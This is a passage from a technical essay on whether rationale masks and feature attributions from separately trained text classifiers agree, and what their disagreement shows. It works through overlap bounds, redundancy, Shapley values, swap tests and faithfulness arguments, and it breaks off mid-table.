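where $a$ is the payoff when the predictor is fitted to the passage that a generator selects, and $b$, which is smaller, is the payoff when it is fitted to the other one. The rate is positive if more than half of the generators start on the right passage. The predictor then moves towards that passage and gives the remaining generators a reason to follow. For odd $n$, the system goes wrong with probability

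$$\sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2}\binom{n}{k}P^k(1-P)^{n-k}.$$

If $w$ is this probability, two separate systems select the same passage with probability $w^2 + (1-w)^2$, so we can also use the argument to predict overlap between systems.

| Generators per system | Wrong passage, $P=0.6$ | Two systems agree, $P=0.6$ | Wrong passage, $P=0.67$ | Two systems agree, $P=0.67$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 33% | 56% |
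| 3 | 35% | 54% | 25% | 62% |
| 9 | 27% | 61% | 14% | 76% |

The researchers estimated the value of 0.67 for beer aroma from the number of reviews that contain both kinds of passage, assuming that a generator starts on each kind as often as it occurs. A real network may instead start with a preference for, say, early sentences. If all the generators share this preference, their starts are not independent, and adding more generators helps less.

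With three generators, the predicted improvement is modest, but the measured gains were sometimes large. After 20 epochs of misleading training on palate, *MGR* reached an F1 of 64.4, while the standard system and A2R both scored 0.6. On beer appearance, F1 rose from 79.8 with three generators to 85.3 with five, then stayed about the same with seven and nine.

Sharing a predictor helps only if the generators stay different long enough to give it varied rationales. Liu and colleagues therefore give the generators different learning rates ($\eta$, $2\eta$ and $3\eta$) and train the predictor at $\eta/3$. With equal learning rates, F1 fell from 66.6 to 57.2 on palate, but only by about two points on appearance and aroma.

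### Do the three generators end up the same?

Liu and colleagues conclude that all three generators have learned to select the same tokens, which would make discarding two of them harmless. Their main evidence is that the first generator's F1 against human annotations was close to the average over the generators, at 83.7 versus 84.1 for appearance, 76.5 versus 76.5 for aroma, and 66.6 versus 66.9 for palate.

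This shows that the choice of which generator to keep hardly affects the score, but the masks could still differ. On palate, each generator misses about a third of the annotated tokens, and the missed tokens could be different for each generator.

The appendix has better evidence, because it plots the difference between the masks of each pair of generators over 1,000 training steps:

$$\frac{\lVert M_i - M_j\rVert_1}{\lVert M_i\rVert_1 + \lVert M_j\rVert_1}.$$

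The numerator counts the tokens that only one of the two masks selects, so the measure equals one minus the F1 between them. Random masks at the densities used here would differ by 0.82 to 0.88. The curves start high and fall to what the paper calls "a small value", but the paper gives no final numbers. The lowest value marked on the vertical axis is 0.1 for appearance and aroma and 0.2 for palate. If the plotting software fitted the axes to the data, as it usually does, the palate masks always differed by more than 0.1. The generators clearly became much more alike, but calling them "the same" is probably too strong.

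Generators that share a predictor could converge completely even if separately trained systems select different tokens. Once the shared predictor has learned to use certain tokens, all three generators do best by selecting those tokens. A single predictor can't interpret the codes of both run C and run D, because the first token means "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. Three generators that share a predictor would therefore have to adopt the same code, while a second system trained from another seed could adopt the opposite one. The generators within each system would then agree perfectly, but the two systems would have no tokens in common.

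The curves suggest that different starting weights in the generator alone do not cause large, lasting disagreement when the predictor is the same. Larger differences between separate systems would then have to come mostly from the predictors and from how each generator and predictor adapt to each other.

### What the F1 scores guarantee

For separate systems, the inequality for three masks gives a minimum overlap. If two runs have the same F1 against the human annotation and all masks are equally large, the runs must share at least $2F_1 - 1$ of their tokens. The single-seed scores of *MGR* are a good case for this, since its masks had almost exactly the same density as the human ones. Suppose a second, independent run scored just as well:

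| Aspect | F1 of each run | Smallest possible share | Smallest possible kappa | Share if the choices are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 83.7 | 67% | 0.60 | 71% |
| Aroma | 76.5 | 53% | 0.44 | 60% |
| Palate | 66.6 | 33% | 0.24 | 46% |

The last column assumes that each run picks its correct tokens at random within the annotated passages and its errors at random outside them. The true overlap is probably higher, since two runs of the same system are likely to do well on the same passages. Most published scores are too low for the inequality to help much, and at an F1 of 50 or below, the minimum overlap is zero. The standard system's average F1 of 66.5 on beer appearance would guarantee 33% overlap if its masks were as large as the human ones, while its 35.6 on hotel cleanliness would not guarantee any overlap.

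Actual repeated runs are available for another version of the beer data, in which the ratings for different aspects are strongly correlated. Liu and colleagues trained *MGR* on it from five seeds at each of three densities, which gives ten pairs of fully separate systems per density. The masks were often larger or smaller than the human ones, so the minimum overlap depends on both precision $P$ and recall $R$. Two masks share at least $(2R-1)|H|$ tokens, and each mask has $|H|R/P$ tokens, so the shared fraction of each mask is at least $2P - P/R$. Using the average scores over the five seeds gives an approximate minimum for the average pair.

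| Aspect | Density | Precision | Recall | Smallest average share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 11.0% | 85.6% | 50.9% | 3% | 11% |
| Appearance | 19.8% | 79.4% | 84.9% | 65% | 20% |
| Appearance | 29.4% | 57.8% | 91.5% | 52% | 29% |
| Aroma | 9.7% | 80.6% | 50.3% | 1% | 10% |
| Aroma | 19.3% | 65.8% | 81.3% | 51% | 19% |
| Aroma | 29.6% | 46.5% | 88.8% | 41% | 30% |
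| Palate | 10.6% | 62.8% | 53.5% | 8% | 11% |
| Palate | 19.6% | 46.3% | 72.8% | 29% | 20% |
| Palate | 29.9% | 26.4% | 63.5% | 11% | 30% |

At a rationale density of about 20%, separately trained systems must agree well beyond chance, with a kappa of at least about 0.57 for appearance and 0.39 for aroma. These are the firmest figures available for independent generators, and they rule out the idea that different random seeds generally produce unrelated rationales. But they come from a system designed to avoid bad equilibria, tested on reviews where one passage usually discusses the rated aspect.

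The rows for masks of about 10% are weaker evidence of agreement. On appearance, 86% of the selected tokens were in the annotated passages, yet the guaranteed overlap is below chance level. The human annotation covers 18.5% of the text, so two runs can both be precise and still select different words within it. The scores therefore show only that the runs find the same passage. Liu and colleagues had five trained systems per setting and a formula for comparing masks, so they could have measured the overlap between runs directly with little extra work.

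## Can two rationales with no tokens in common both be correct?

Suppose a classifier labels a hotel review positive if it contains at least one of the words "excellent", "terrific" and "wonderful". The review of runs A and B contains all three. A rationale that marks only one of these words is correct in the sense that the word is enough to produce the label, so there are three correct rationales with no tokens in common. But the label doesn't depend on any one of the words, because the classifier would still label the review positive if that word were removed.

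If a classifier needs only one of the three words in this review to assign its label, each word is sufficient on its own and none is necessary. If another classifier requires all three, each word is necessary and every sufficient rationale must include all of them, so any two sufficient rationales overlap. Both classifiers give this review the same label, so we can't tell from the label which kind of classifier produced it.

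### Scores that hide the difference

Let the output be 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Each of the three words then gets the following scores:

| Score of each word | Any one word is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with this word alone | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output when only this word is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 |

SHAP approximates Shapley values, which average each word's contribution over all orders of adding the words. The first word added gets all the credit if any one word is enough, and the last gets it if all three are needed. Each word comes first in a third of the orders and last in a third, so its value is the same for both classifiers. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, a 2022 paper on hate speech detection, argues that a single importance score is ambiguous for a similar reason and scores necessity and sufficiency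 separately.

If an explainer may mark only one word, small differences between training runs determine which of the three tied words it marks. Two runs would then mark the same word a third of the time, for an average kappa of 0.29 on the sixteen-token review, even if both classifiers respond to all three words in the same way.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average in the Shapley value with the minimum, because a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are known. This is useful for choosing which columns of a dataset to keep, but it doesn't help here. The minimum is 0 for every word under both classifiers, since a word that needs the other two adds nothing when it comes first. The paper's guarantee assumes that a feature that adds nothing at one point will still add nothing once more features are known, which is false for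 the classifier that needs all three words.

Here, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

A full answer for the first classifier would be "excellent or terrific or wonderful". *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that some researchers call such a list of all the sufficient reasons the "complete reason". Giving only one item from the list can mislead, even though it is true. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) points out that when a decision has several independent grounds, the owner of a biased model can hide the bias by giving only explanations that leave out the biased feature.

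### How redundant is real text?

Zafar and colleagues could only suggest redundancy as a cause of the low overlap between retrained classifiers, but *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) supports the idea that text is redundant. The study removed tokens from human-marked rationales and measured how quickly the remaining tokens stopped being sufficient. Sufficiency fell slowly on full film reviews, single sentences from film reviews and comments containing personal attacks. The paper attributes this to redundancy, particularly in the full reviews. MultiRC rationales are designed to consist of several sentences that depend on each other, so redundancy is a less likely reason for disagreement there.

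Redundancy is rarely as complete as in the example. Suppose a classifier computes a score that starts at −2 and rises by 4 for each of the three words, then converts the score into a probability with the logistic function. One word alone gives a probability of 88%, which is enough to assign the label, and all three give 99.995%. Removing any one of the three lowers the probability by only 0.24 percentage points, but it lowers the score by 4.

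Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes a similar point about the internal components of neural networks. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it, the bottle still breaks when one throw is stopped, so a test that removes one cause at a time misses both. But Mueller adds that effects in networks are often additive, so each cause makes a measurable difference. Checking the score before it is converted into a probability should therefore reveal many tokens that appear unnecessary when only the label is checked.

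### Searching for every disjoint subset

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, developed a method that looks for several rationales for one prediction of a trained model. Let $f$ be the model's output, $\tau$ the threshold for the decision, and $x_S$ the text with every token outside $S$ hidden. The method looks for disjoint subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that meet three criteria:

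1. Each subset is sufficient: $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$.
2. Each subset is minimal: no smaller set inside $S_k$ reaches $\tau$.
3. The collection is complete: the tokens outside all the subsets together give an output below $\tau$.

Checking every possible subset would take too long, so the method hides tokens one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least, until the whole text is hidden. It then restores the tokens in reverse order and stops when the output reaches the threshold $\tau$. The restored tokens are the first subset. The method keeps these tokens hidden and repeats the search on the rest of the text, until the output for the remaining tokens no longer reaches $\tau$. For a text of 100 tokens, the first search takes 5,050 evaluations of the model.

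The search has to continue until no tokens are left because the output can fall below the threshold and rise again as more tokens are removed. Stopping at the first fall could produce a larger subset than necessary. Even with the full search, the method guarantees only that removing any single token from a subset would push the output below the threshold, so a smaller subset may exist.

If any one of the three words is enough for the classifier, the method returns three subsets of one word each, and if all three are needed, it returns one subset of three. If any two are enough but one is not, the method finds one pair and stops, because the third word alone isn't sufficient. It never reports the third word, even though that word belongs to two of the three minimal sufficient subsets. The number of disjoint subsets can therefore be smaller than the number of alternative rationales.

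Carter and colleagues applied the method to a recurrent network that predicts beer ratings from 0 to 1, with 0.85 as the threshold for a strongly positive prediction. In one review, which calls the beer's nose "phenomenal" and lists vanilla, bourbon and maple syrup among its smells, they found three disjoint subsets for the positive aroma prediction. Most reviews yielded only one or two. The median subset length was 3.9% of the text. Generators trained on beer reviews usually select 10% to 20%, which would often leave room for two such subsets in a mask. Redundancy alone therefore shouldn't often leave two generators with no tokens in common, although a lower threshold would probably have produced more subsets per review.

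Carter and colleagues also tested this network and a convolutional one on each other's subsets. The two were about equally accurate (their predictions for aroma correlated with the true ratings at 0.76 and 0.74), but one network's subsets were usually insufficient for the other. General praise was often sufficient for the convolutional network. "Delicious" alone was a sufficient subset 56 times, always for that network. They conclude that the networks base their positive predictions on different evidence.

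This test exaggerates the difference somewhat. A minimal subset tends to only just reach the threshold, so if the first network gives it 0.86 and the second gives it 0.80, it counts as insufficient for the second, even though both outputs are clearly positive. The networks also differed in architecture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the seed.

### Pixels that only one network can read

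A study of images did test a new seed. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used backward selection to keep 5% of the pixels in each picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Four people classified 100 of these reduced pictures with an average accuracy of 19.2%, compared with roughly 94% for people on complete pictures. The networks classified the reduced pictures about as accurately as the full ones, and with slightly more confidence.

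But the pixels were mainly useful to the network used to select them. One network classified its own reduced pictures with 94.8% accuracy. On the same pictures, a separately trained copy of that architecture was 25.8% accurate, and networks of two other architectures were 29.2% and 27.5% accurate. Guessing would give 10%. Accuracy therefore fell about as much with a new training run as with a new architecture.

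The researchers then trained new networks on the reduced pictures alone. These did very well on reduced test pictures:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full pictures | New ResNet20 on its pixels | New ResNet18 on its pixels | New VGG16 on its pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

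Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that don't depend on a particular model. In the table, however, accuracy depends on the network that chose the pixels and hardly at all on the one trained on them. ResNet20 is 92.5% accurate when trained on full images, but 94.9% accurate when trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose. The selection kept the pixels that best supported the first network's predicted class, so another possible explanation is that the new networks partly learned to recover that prediction from which pixels were kept.

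Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe how this can happen in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, and an explainer correctly identifies the object's pixels. Removing them leaves a hole on the same side, so a network trained on the altered pictures can still answer correctly from the hole's position.

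### Sufficient is not the same as used

A subset of tokens can be enough to produce the right label on its own without having influenced the model's prediction on the whole text. Philosophers call this preemption. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and one rock hits it first, the other would have broken it but didn't. Mueller notes that researchers have found something like this inside language models, where some components take over when others are switched off. Similarly, "terrific" might affect a classifier's prediction only when "excellent" is missing. In a text with both words, "terrific" would be a sufficient subset that played no part in the prediction.

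Whether a rationale is sufficient also depends on what replaces the hidden tokens. Carter and colleagues replace each hidden word with an average word vector, so "excellent" may be sufficient in their sense even if "not excellent" would get a negative label. Stricter definitions, which *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* also covers, require the prediction to stay the same whatever the other features are. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* finds that tests of sufficiency also reflect the effect of the surrounding context, which can interfere with the information in the rationale.

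Another problem is that most classifiers never see text with missing tokens during training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a classifier's response to such text therefore depends partly on the random seed and other choices unrelated to the evidence. In their example, a model has learned the sentiment of single words. Hiding the only word in an input leaves just a placeholder, which never appeared in the training data, so the model can't have learned from the data how to respond to it.

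As a remedy, they tested adding a copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden at random. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, they searched at random for tokens that would preserve the model's confidence. With only the selected tokens, ordinary BERT models were 1.5 percentage points more confident than with the full text, while models trained with the masked copies were 15.4 points less confident. Many of the subsets that seem sufficient for an ordinary model may therefore be artefacts of how it reacts to unfamiliar input. However, sufficiency changed little on the other datasets.

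### A swap test for two generators

In selective rationalization, a rationale is nearly guaranteed to be sufficient for its own system's predictor, because that predictor sees nothing else. If the generators from runs A and B select different tokens and both systems are accurate, exchanging the rationales is a more informative test. Run A's predictor labels the texts from run B's rationales, and vice versa. A third model trained with neither generator, like the evaluation model of Jethani and colleagues, labels the texts from each set of rationales.

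Runs A and B both select "great", which may be enough for either predictor to predict the label, so the exchange should use only the tokens unique to each mask. The same number of random tokens from the same texts gives a baseline. With two equally common labels and 500 reviews, guessing would almost always give an accuracy between 45% and 55%.

| Other run's predictor | Judge | Most likely explanation |
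|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Redundancy: the text contains several pieces of evidence, and each generator selected some of them |
| Near chance | Accurate | Both masks contain evidence, but each predictor has learned to read only its own generator's choices |
| Near chance or below | Near chance | Private codes |
| Accurate | Near chance | A code that both runs share, or evidence that the judge can't read |

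Runs C and D, whose generators encode the label in the position of a single token, would fall in the third row, with an accuracy of zero after the exchange. Zero accuracy is stronger evidence of a code than accuracy near 50%, because uninformative tokens wouldn't produce the wrong label so reliably. The fourth row could arise if one generator selects the first token in positive reviews and the last in negative reviews, while the other selects the second and the second-to-last. Their masks would never overlap, but each predictor could still infer the label from the other generator's mask.

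The second row is what we would expect from interlocking, so a failed exchange is not enough to show that the masks are codes.

The answer depends largely on how the judge was trained. A model trained only on full texts may fail on fragments that contain good evidence, so the third and fourth rows are inconclusive. Training on the generators' own masks would be worse, since the judge could then learn their codes. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) raises both problems for human rationales. Random masks avoid them in principle, but they failed when Liu and colleagues trained a predictor only on random selections from beer reviews. The approach of Hase and colleagues looks more promising because it keeps the full texts in training, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

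A judge's accuracy doesn't show that a rationale is correct either. Suppose a review says that the breakfast was excellent and the room was dirty. A generator that has already predicted the label from the whole text can select "excellent" if the label is positive and "dirty" if it is negative. The judge will then recover the label from a real word of praise or complaint, although the choice between them depended on text outside the rationale. One warning sign would be a judge that is more accurate on the rationales than on the full texts, as ResNet20 was on ResNet18's pixels.

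The judge is also a separate model, so its accuracy shows what a reader could learn from the words, not how run A's predictor uses them. To test the predictor directly, a researcher can take the words that run A selected in a negative review and put them in the positions it selected in a positive review of the same length. If the prediction changes to negative, the predictor responds to the words; if it stays positive, as it would for run C, the predictor responds to their positions. The prediction would also change under a code that uses full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones, but the judge's accuracy on those tokens should be near chance.

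## What does disagreement show about the true basis of a prediction?

A developer could read run A's mask for the hotel review (great, hotel, excellent, location) as showing which words this trained classifier used. A researcher could read it as showing which words classifiers trained on such reviews usually use, and the hotel's manager as showing which words make the review positive. Run B's different mask is evidence against the researcher's reading but not the developer's, since run B is a different classifier. It may also be evidence against the manager's reading, depending on how many pieces of evidence the review contains.

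| Claim | Disagreement that counts against it |
|---|---|
| This trained model used these tokens | Explainer seeds disagree about the same model |
| Models trained this way usually use these tokens | Masks disagree after retraining |
| These tokens determine the label | Masks from accurate models disagree, although only one set of tokens could be right |

The claim about one trained model can be true however much the seeds disagree. The claim about models in general needs many runs, because a single run gives only one model. The claim about the label is the most ambitious. What makes a review positive doesn't depend on the seed, so if the mask changes with the seed, it must partly reflect the model or the explainer.

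### The argument that some mask must be unfaithful

Sceptics of explanations often take disagreement as proof that something is wrong with the explainer. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The two models make the same predictions.
2. Models that make the same predictions use the same reasoning.
3. A faithful explainer returns the mask that reflects a model's reasoning.
4. The two masks differ.

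If all four are true, at least one of the masks is unfaithful.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the Model Assumption, and derive from it that an explainer is unfaithful if it interprets two models differently when they make the same decisions. They present it as an assumption that researchers were already relying on, often without stating it, and leave the question of its merit for later work. They also describe how others have used it, by deliberately training models that copy another model's predictions but yield different explanations.

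Classifiers can make the same predictions while relying on different words. Suppose one classifier uses only the word "terrific" and another uses only "wonderful", and every review in the test set contains both words or neither. The classifiers then agree on every test review. An explainer that marks "terrific" for the first and "wonderful" for the second is correct about both, even though the two masks have no words in common.

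Someone could object that the two classifiers don't really make the same predictions, since they would disagree on a review with only one of the words. This objection leads to a stricter principle from Sundararajan and colleagues, that networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive equal attributions. They reason that a network may have more weights than it needs to represent a function, so training from different seeds can produce different weights for the same function, and an attribution should not depend on which weights training reached.

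This principle is much easier to defend than the Model Assumption. It requires only that if two networks' outputs depend on the input in the same way, accounts of that dependence should be the same, even if the networks work differently internally. But it covers far fewer cases. It doesn't cover Zafar and colleagues' retrained classifiers, for instance, because they didn't agree on every label.

The phrase "the same predictions" therefore has two senses in the sceptical argument. If it means the same labels on the texts compared, the first premise is true but the second is false. If it means equal outputs on all inputs, the second premise is reasonable, at least for attributions, but the first is almost never true of two separately trained networks.

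One result from Sundararajan and colleagues helps the sceptic. They show that layer-wise relevance propagation breaks their requirement because it replaces gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule doesn't hold. Two networks that compute exactly the same function could therefore receive different explanations. The studies of French news used a later version of this method, so some of the disagreement they found may reflect how the networks implement a function rather than which function they compute. This is probably not the main cause, since explanations from the same method agreed almost perfectly when a single name decided the label.

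### Identical labels, unrelated gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that a classifier's predicted labels place almost no restriction on its gradients. For any classifier with two labels and any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function $g$, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the gradients of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily narrow band around the decision boundary.

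The proof builds the second classifier's score $\hat h$ directly. For some small constant $c > 0$,

$$\hat h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{where the first classifier's label is positive,} \\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{where it is negative.} \end{cases}$$

The score is at least $c$ in the positive regions and at most $-c$ in the negative ones, so the labels match. In each region the construction only adds a constant to $g$, which leaves the gradient unchanged. Inside the band, the score shrinks smoothly to zero, which avoids a jump at the boundary.

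As an example, let $t$ stand for "terrific" and $\ell$ for "location", each between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The original classifier has the score $t - 0.5$ and ignores "location". Choosing $g = \ell$ and $c = 0.1$ gives a rebuilt classifier with these scores:

| Words in the review | Original score | Rebuilt score | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 1.1 | positive |
| "terrific" only | 0.5 | 0.1 | positive |
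| "location" only | −0.5 | −0.1 | negative |
| Neither | −0.5 | −1.1 | negative |

With both words present, the original classifier has a gradient of 1 for "terrific" and 0 for "location", while the rebuilt one has 0 and 1. Masks showing only the most important token would not overlap, although the two classifiers give every possible input the same label. Both gradients are correct, because a slight change to "location" changes the rebuilt classifier's score and a slight change to "terrific" doesn't. Removing "terrific" entirely, however, makes both labels negative, and integrated gradients from a blank review would rank "terrific" first for both classifiers (by about 1.2 to 1.0 for the rebuilt one).

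The theorem shows that two classifiers can give equal labels but have different gradients. This doesn't conflict with the requirement of Sundararajan and colleagues, because the two classifiers have different scores. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such pairs, so Black and colleagues tested this by training hundreds of networks per dataset and comparing the five features with the largest gradients. The table gives the average fraction of these features that two explanations shared, for four tabular datasets. The baseline compares the same network's explanations of different cases.

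| Dataset | Features | Same network, different cases | Same case, new seed | Same case, one training row left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult (income) | 96 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizure | 178 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 32 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

German Credit is weak support for the theorem's relevance, because the networks often disagreed on the label. In a typical group of 24 networks, 57% of cases produced at least one disagreement. The seizure data is stronger evidence, because the networks were about 98% accurate and only 6% of cases produced any disagreement within a group. Yet two networks explaining the same brain recording had no more top features in common than one network explaining two different recordings. Exact matching probably overstates this difference between explanations, since the features are successive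 readings of one signal and neighbouring readings carry much the same information.

The last column shows that leaving out a single training row changed about half of the top five features on German Credit. Removing one applicant from the training data can't have changed what determines whether another applicant is a good credit risk.

Black and colleagues suggest that training can end at several equally good solutions that correspond to distinct rationales. Apicella and colleagues call this "decision-basis multiplicity". They take low overlap between attributions as evidence that two models associate a prediction with different features, but not as conclusive evidence that the models work by different causal mechanisms.

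### What a faithful mask has to reflect

The premise about faithful explainers assumes that exactly one mask reflects each way of reasoning. This assumption fails when several words are each sufficient for the prediction. An explainer that can mark only one of them can mark different words for two identical classifiers, and both masks would still be faithful.

Even without ties, how to divide credit is partly a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, which limits the output throughout, while Shapley values give each input half. Both methods assign the same attributions to networks that produce the same outputs for every input, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers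 somewhat subjective.

A mask is also a coarse summary. There are 1,820 ways to select four tokens from sixteen, and far more ways for a network to process a review, so many different processes must share a mask. Identical masks therefore do not prove identical reasoning either. Because explanations lose information in this way, Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that could differ between models, tasks or regions of the input. By that standard, even a sound version of the sceptical argument would show only that at least one mask is not perfectly faithful, which they would expect of nearly any explanation.

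*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how changing the input affects the output, and if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. The paper's 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, learned from texts with masked tokens, so its training covered inputs with missing tokens. This definition can be tested on one model at a time and doesn't require a second model to give the same result.

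Madsen and colleagues regard disagreement between models as a deeper problem than unfaithfulness, because even a faithful attribution depends on which model the training happened to produce. They propose fixing the interface in advance, so that every run represents a missing token the same way and uses the same list of human-readable concepts. This makes the attributions of two runs easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that the runs depend on the same tokens.

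The remaining premise, that the masks differ, is the easiest to check. The difference should be larger than sampling error in the explainer or near-ties would produce. If it is, and both models are accurate and agree on the label, then the models base the label on different tokens, or the explainer misreports at least one of the models, or both. Disagreement alone doesn't show which of these is true. In every case, neither mask can be taken on its own as the set of tokens that such models use, which is the strongest conclusion the sceptical argument supports.

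The sceptic has a stronger case when two explainers trained from different seeds disagree about the same trained model. The model's predictions and reasoning are the same in both cases, so if the masks differ by more than ties can explain, at least one of them is wrong about that model.

### How accurate can disagreeing masks be?

Suppose that one true mask exists and has the same size as both rationales. If the rationales share a fraction $s$ of their tokens, the counting argument for overlap with a third mask limits the fraction of the true mask that they recover on average:

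$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_A + \mathrm{acc}_B}{2} \le \frac{1+s}{2}.$$

Two masks that share half of their tokens can average at most 75% accuracy, and two masks with no tokens in common can average at most 50%. The limit doesn't show which mask is more accurate. If they share half, one mask could be perfect and the other 50% accurate, both could be 75% accurate, or both could be entirely wrong.

More runs make the limit stricter. Let $M$ masks of $k$ tokens share a fraction $s$ on average over all pairs, let $p_t$ be the share of runs that select token $t$, and let $H$ be the true mask. The average accuracy is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in H} p_t$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum by the sum of its squares, then gives

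$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_t p_t^2} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)s}{M}}.$$

As the number of runs grows, the right-hand side approaches $\sqrt{s}$. If seeds generally share half of their tokens, a typical run recovers at most 71% of the true mask. Both limits also hold for averages over many texts.

KernelSHAP suits these formulas because the true mask certainly exists. It consists of the ten tokens with the highest exact Shapley values for the classifier. With 200 altered copies per Yelp review, two runs shared an average of 2.47 of their top ten tokens, so the five runs by Yang and colleagues recovered at most 62% of the exact top ten on average. If 2.47 is close to the average over all possible seeds, a typical run recovers no more than about half. With 8,000 copies, the runs shared 6.93 tokens, which raises the two limits to 85% and 83%. We can calculate these limits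 without knowing the exact Shapley values.

The formula also limits how well any one mask can represent several retrained classifiers, and therefore limits claims about which tokens such models usually use. The top tokens from integrated gradients had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, so two classifiers' masks shared about 72% of their tokens on average. Whichever mask a researcher chose for each text, it could match the two classifiers' masks on at most about 86% of their tokens on average.

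Disagreement between masks is not evidence against the claim about each trained model, because each classifier can have its own true mask, and two masks with no tokens in common can then both be perfect. The claim about the label may also allow more than one true mask, if a review contains several sets of tokens that would each be enough to determine the label. Masks can also differ without error when each is too small to include every relevant token. For example, if 15 tokens determine the label and two masks of 10 tokens share five, every selected token can be correct.

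High agreement does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy, because runs can share an error and a method can favor the same tokens in every model. Gradient explanations of a classifier overlapped as much with those of an untrained classifier as with those of a retrained one. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, found a clearer case in tabular data. They explained 27 models that predict wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, and LIME ranked the same measurement first for almost every model and wine. When they shifted one measurement at a time, the sizes of the changes in the prediction had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with LIME's scores. In 20% of cases, shifting the top-ranked measurement changed the prediction no more than shifting the bottom-ranked one.

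Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one measurement really dominates in all 27 models or whether LIME hides differences between them. Their models are all built from decision trees, whose predictions change in steps, so shifting an important feature by a fixed amount can leave the prediction unchanged. Still, nobody could have detected these failures from the agreement between the explanations.

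### Is each mask right about its own model?

*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* concludes that the explanation of a single model "is insufficient and may be arbitrary". When many equally accurate models agree on a text's label, presenting one model's explanation means picking from a distribution of explanations without describing that distribution. In the worst case, every possible explanation would be equally likely, and the choice between them would be meaningless.

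The study uses an automated court judgment to illustrate the problem. A litigant could receive any of many very different explanations that are equally good by the algorithm's criteria, and seeing only one plausible explanation would hide this. According to the study, this is less troubling if the explanations form a few clusters that correspond to different reasonable readings of the law.

The obvious reply is that only one model decided the case, so the 99 models nobody used are irrelevant to a litigant who wants to know why that model ruled as it did. A mask that correctly identifies what the deployed model relied on is true, no matter how many other models would have relied on something else. The study acknowledges that different procedures can reach the same solution. It also leaves open whether the variation comes from unfaithful explanations, and suggests that scores for single tokens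 may be too simple for models that combine many features.

The reply is correct about the deployed model, but the study's concern remains, because a true explanation can still describe an accident of training. A litigant who sees only the mask learns which phrase the ruling rested on, but not that another seed would have produced the same ruling from a different phrase, which is important to know about the ruling. The reply also doesn't justify using the mask to draw conclusions about legal texts or about how such models work in general.

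A mask can be right about its own model, but the reply also needs evidence that it is. Spieker and colleagues tested this on the wine data and on California house prices, using pairs of models whose explanations ranked different features first. If both explanations are right, each model should be more sensitive than the other to the feature its own explanation ranks first. The table shows how often this expectation failed.

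| Data and method | Pairs with different top features | Failures among those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, SHAP | 10% | 76% |
| House prices, LIME | 3% | 72% |
| Wine, SHAP | 12% | 66% |
| Wine, LIME | under 1% | too few to measure |

The test requires two comparisons to be correct, so random guessing would fail it 75% of the time. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations are often artefacts of the explainer. That is a fair reading of these numbers, but the test is demanding for SHAP, which can give a low score to a feature close to its average value even if the model is very sensitive to it. Many of the differing pairs may also involve two features of nearly equal importance, in which case it matters little which one ranks first. The evidence is strong enough that nobody should take the reply for granted, but too limited to reject it for text classifiers.

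A similar test would be easy to run on text. Suppose masks A and B explain two classifiers that both label the hotel review positive. The researcher removes the two words that only A's mask contains, then separately the two that only B's mask contains, and records how far each classifier's score falls before its conversion into a probability. If each mask is right about its own classifier, the results might look like this:

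| Words removed | Fall in classifier A's score | Fall in classifier B's score |
|---|---|---|
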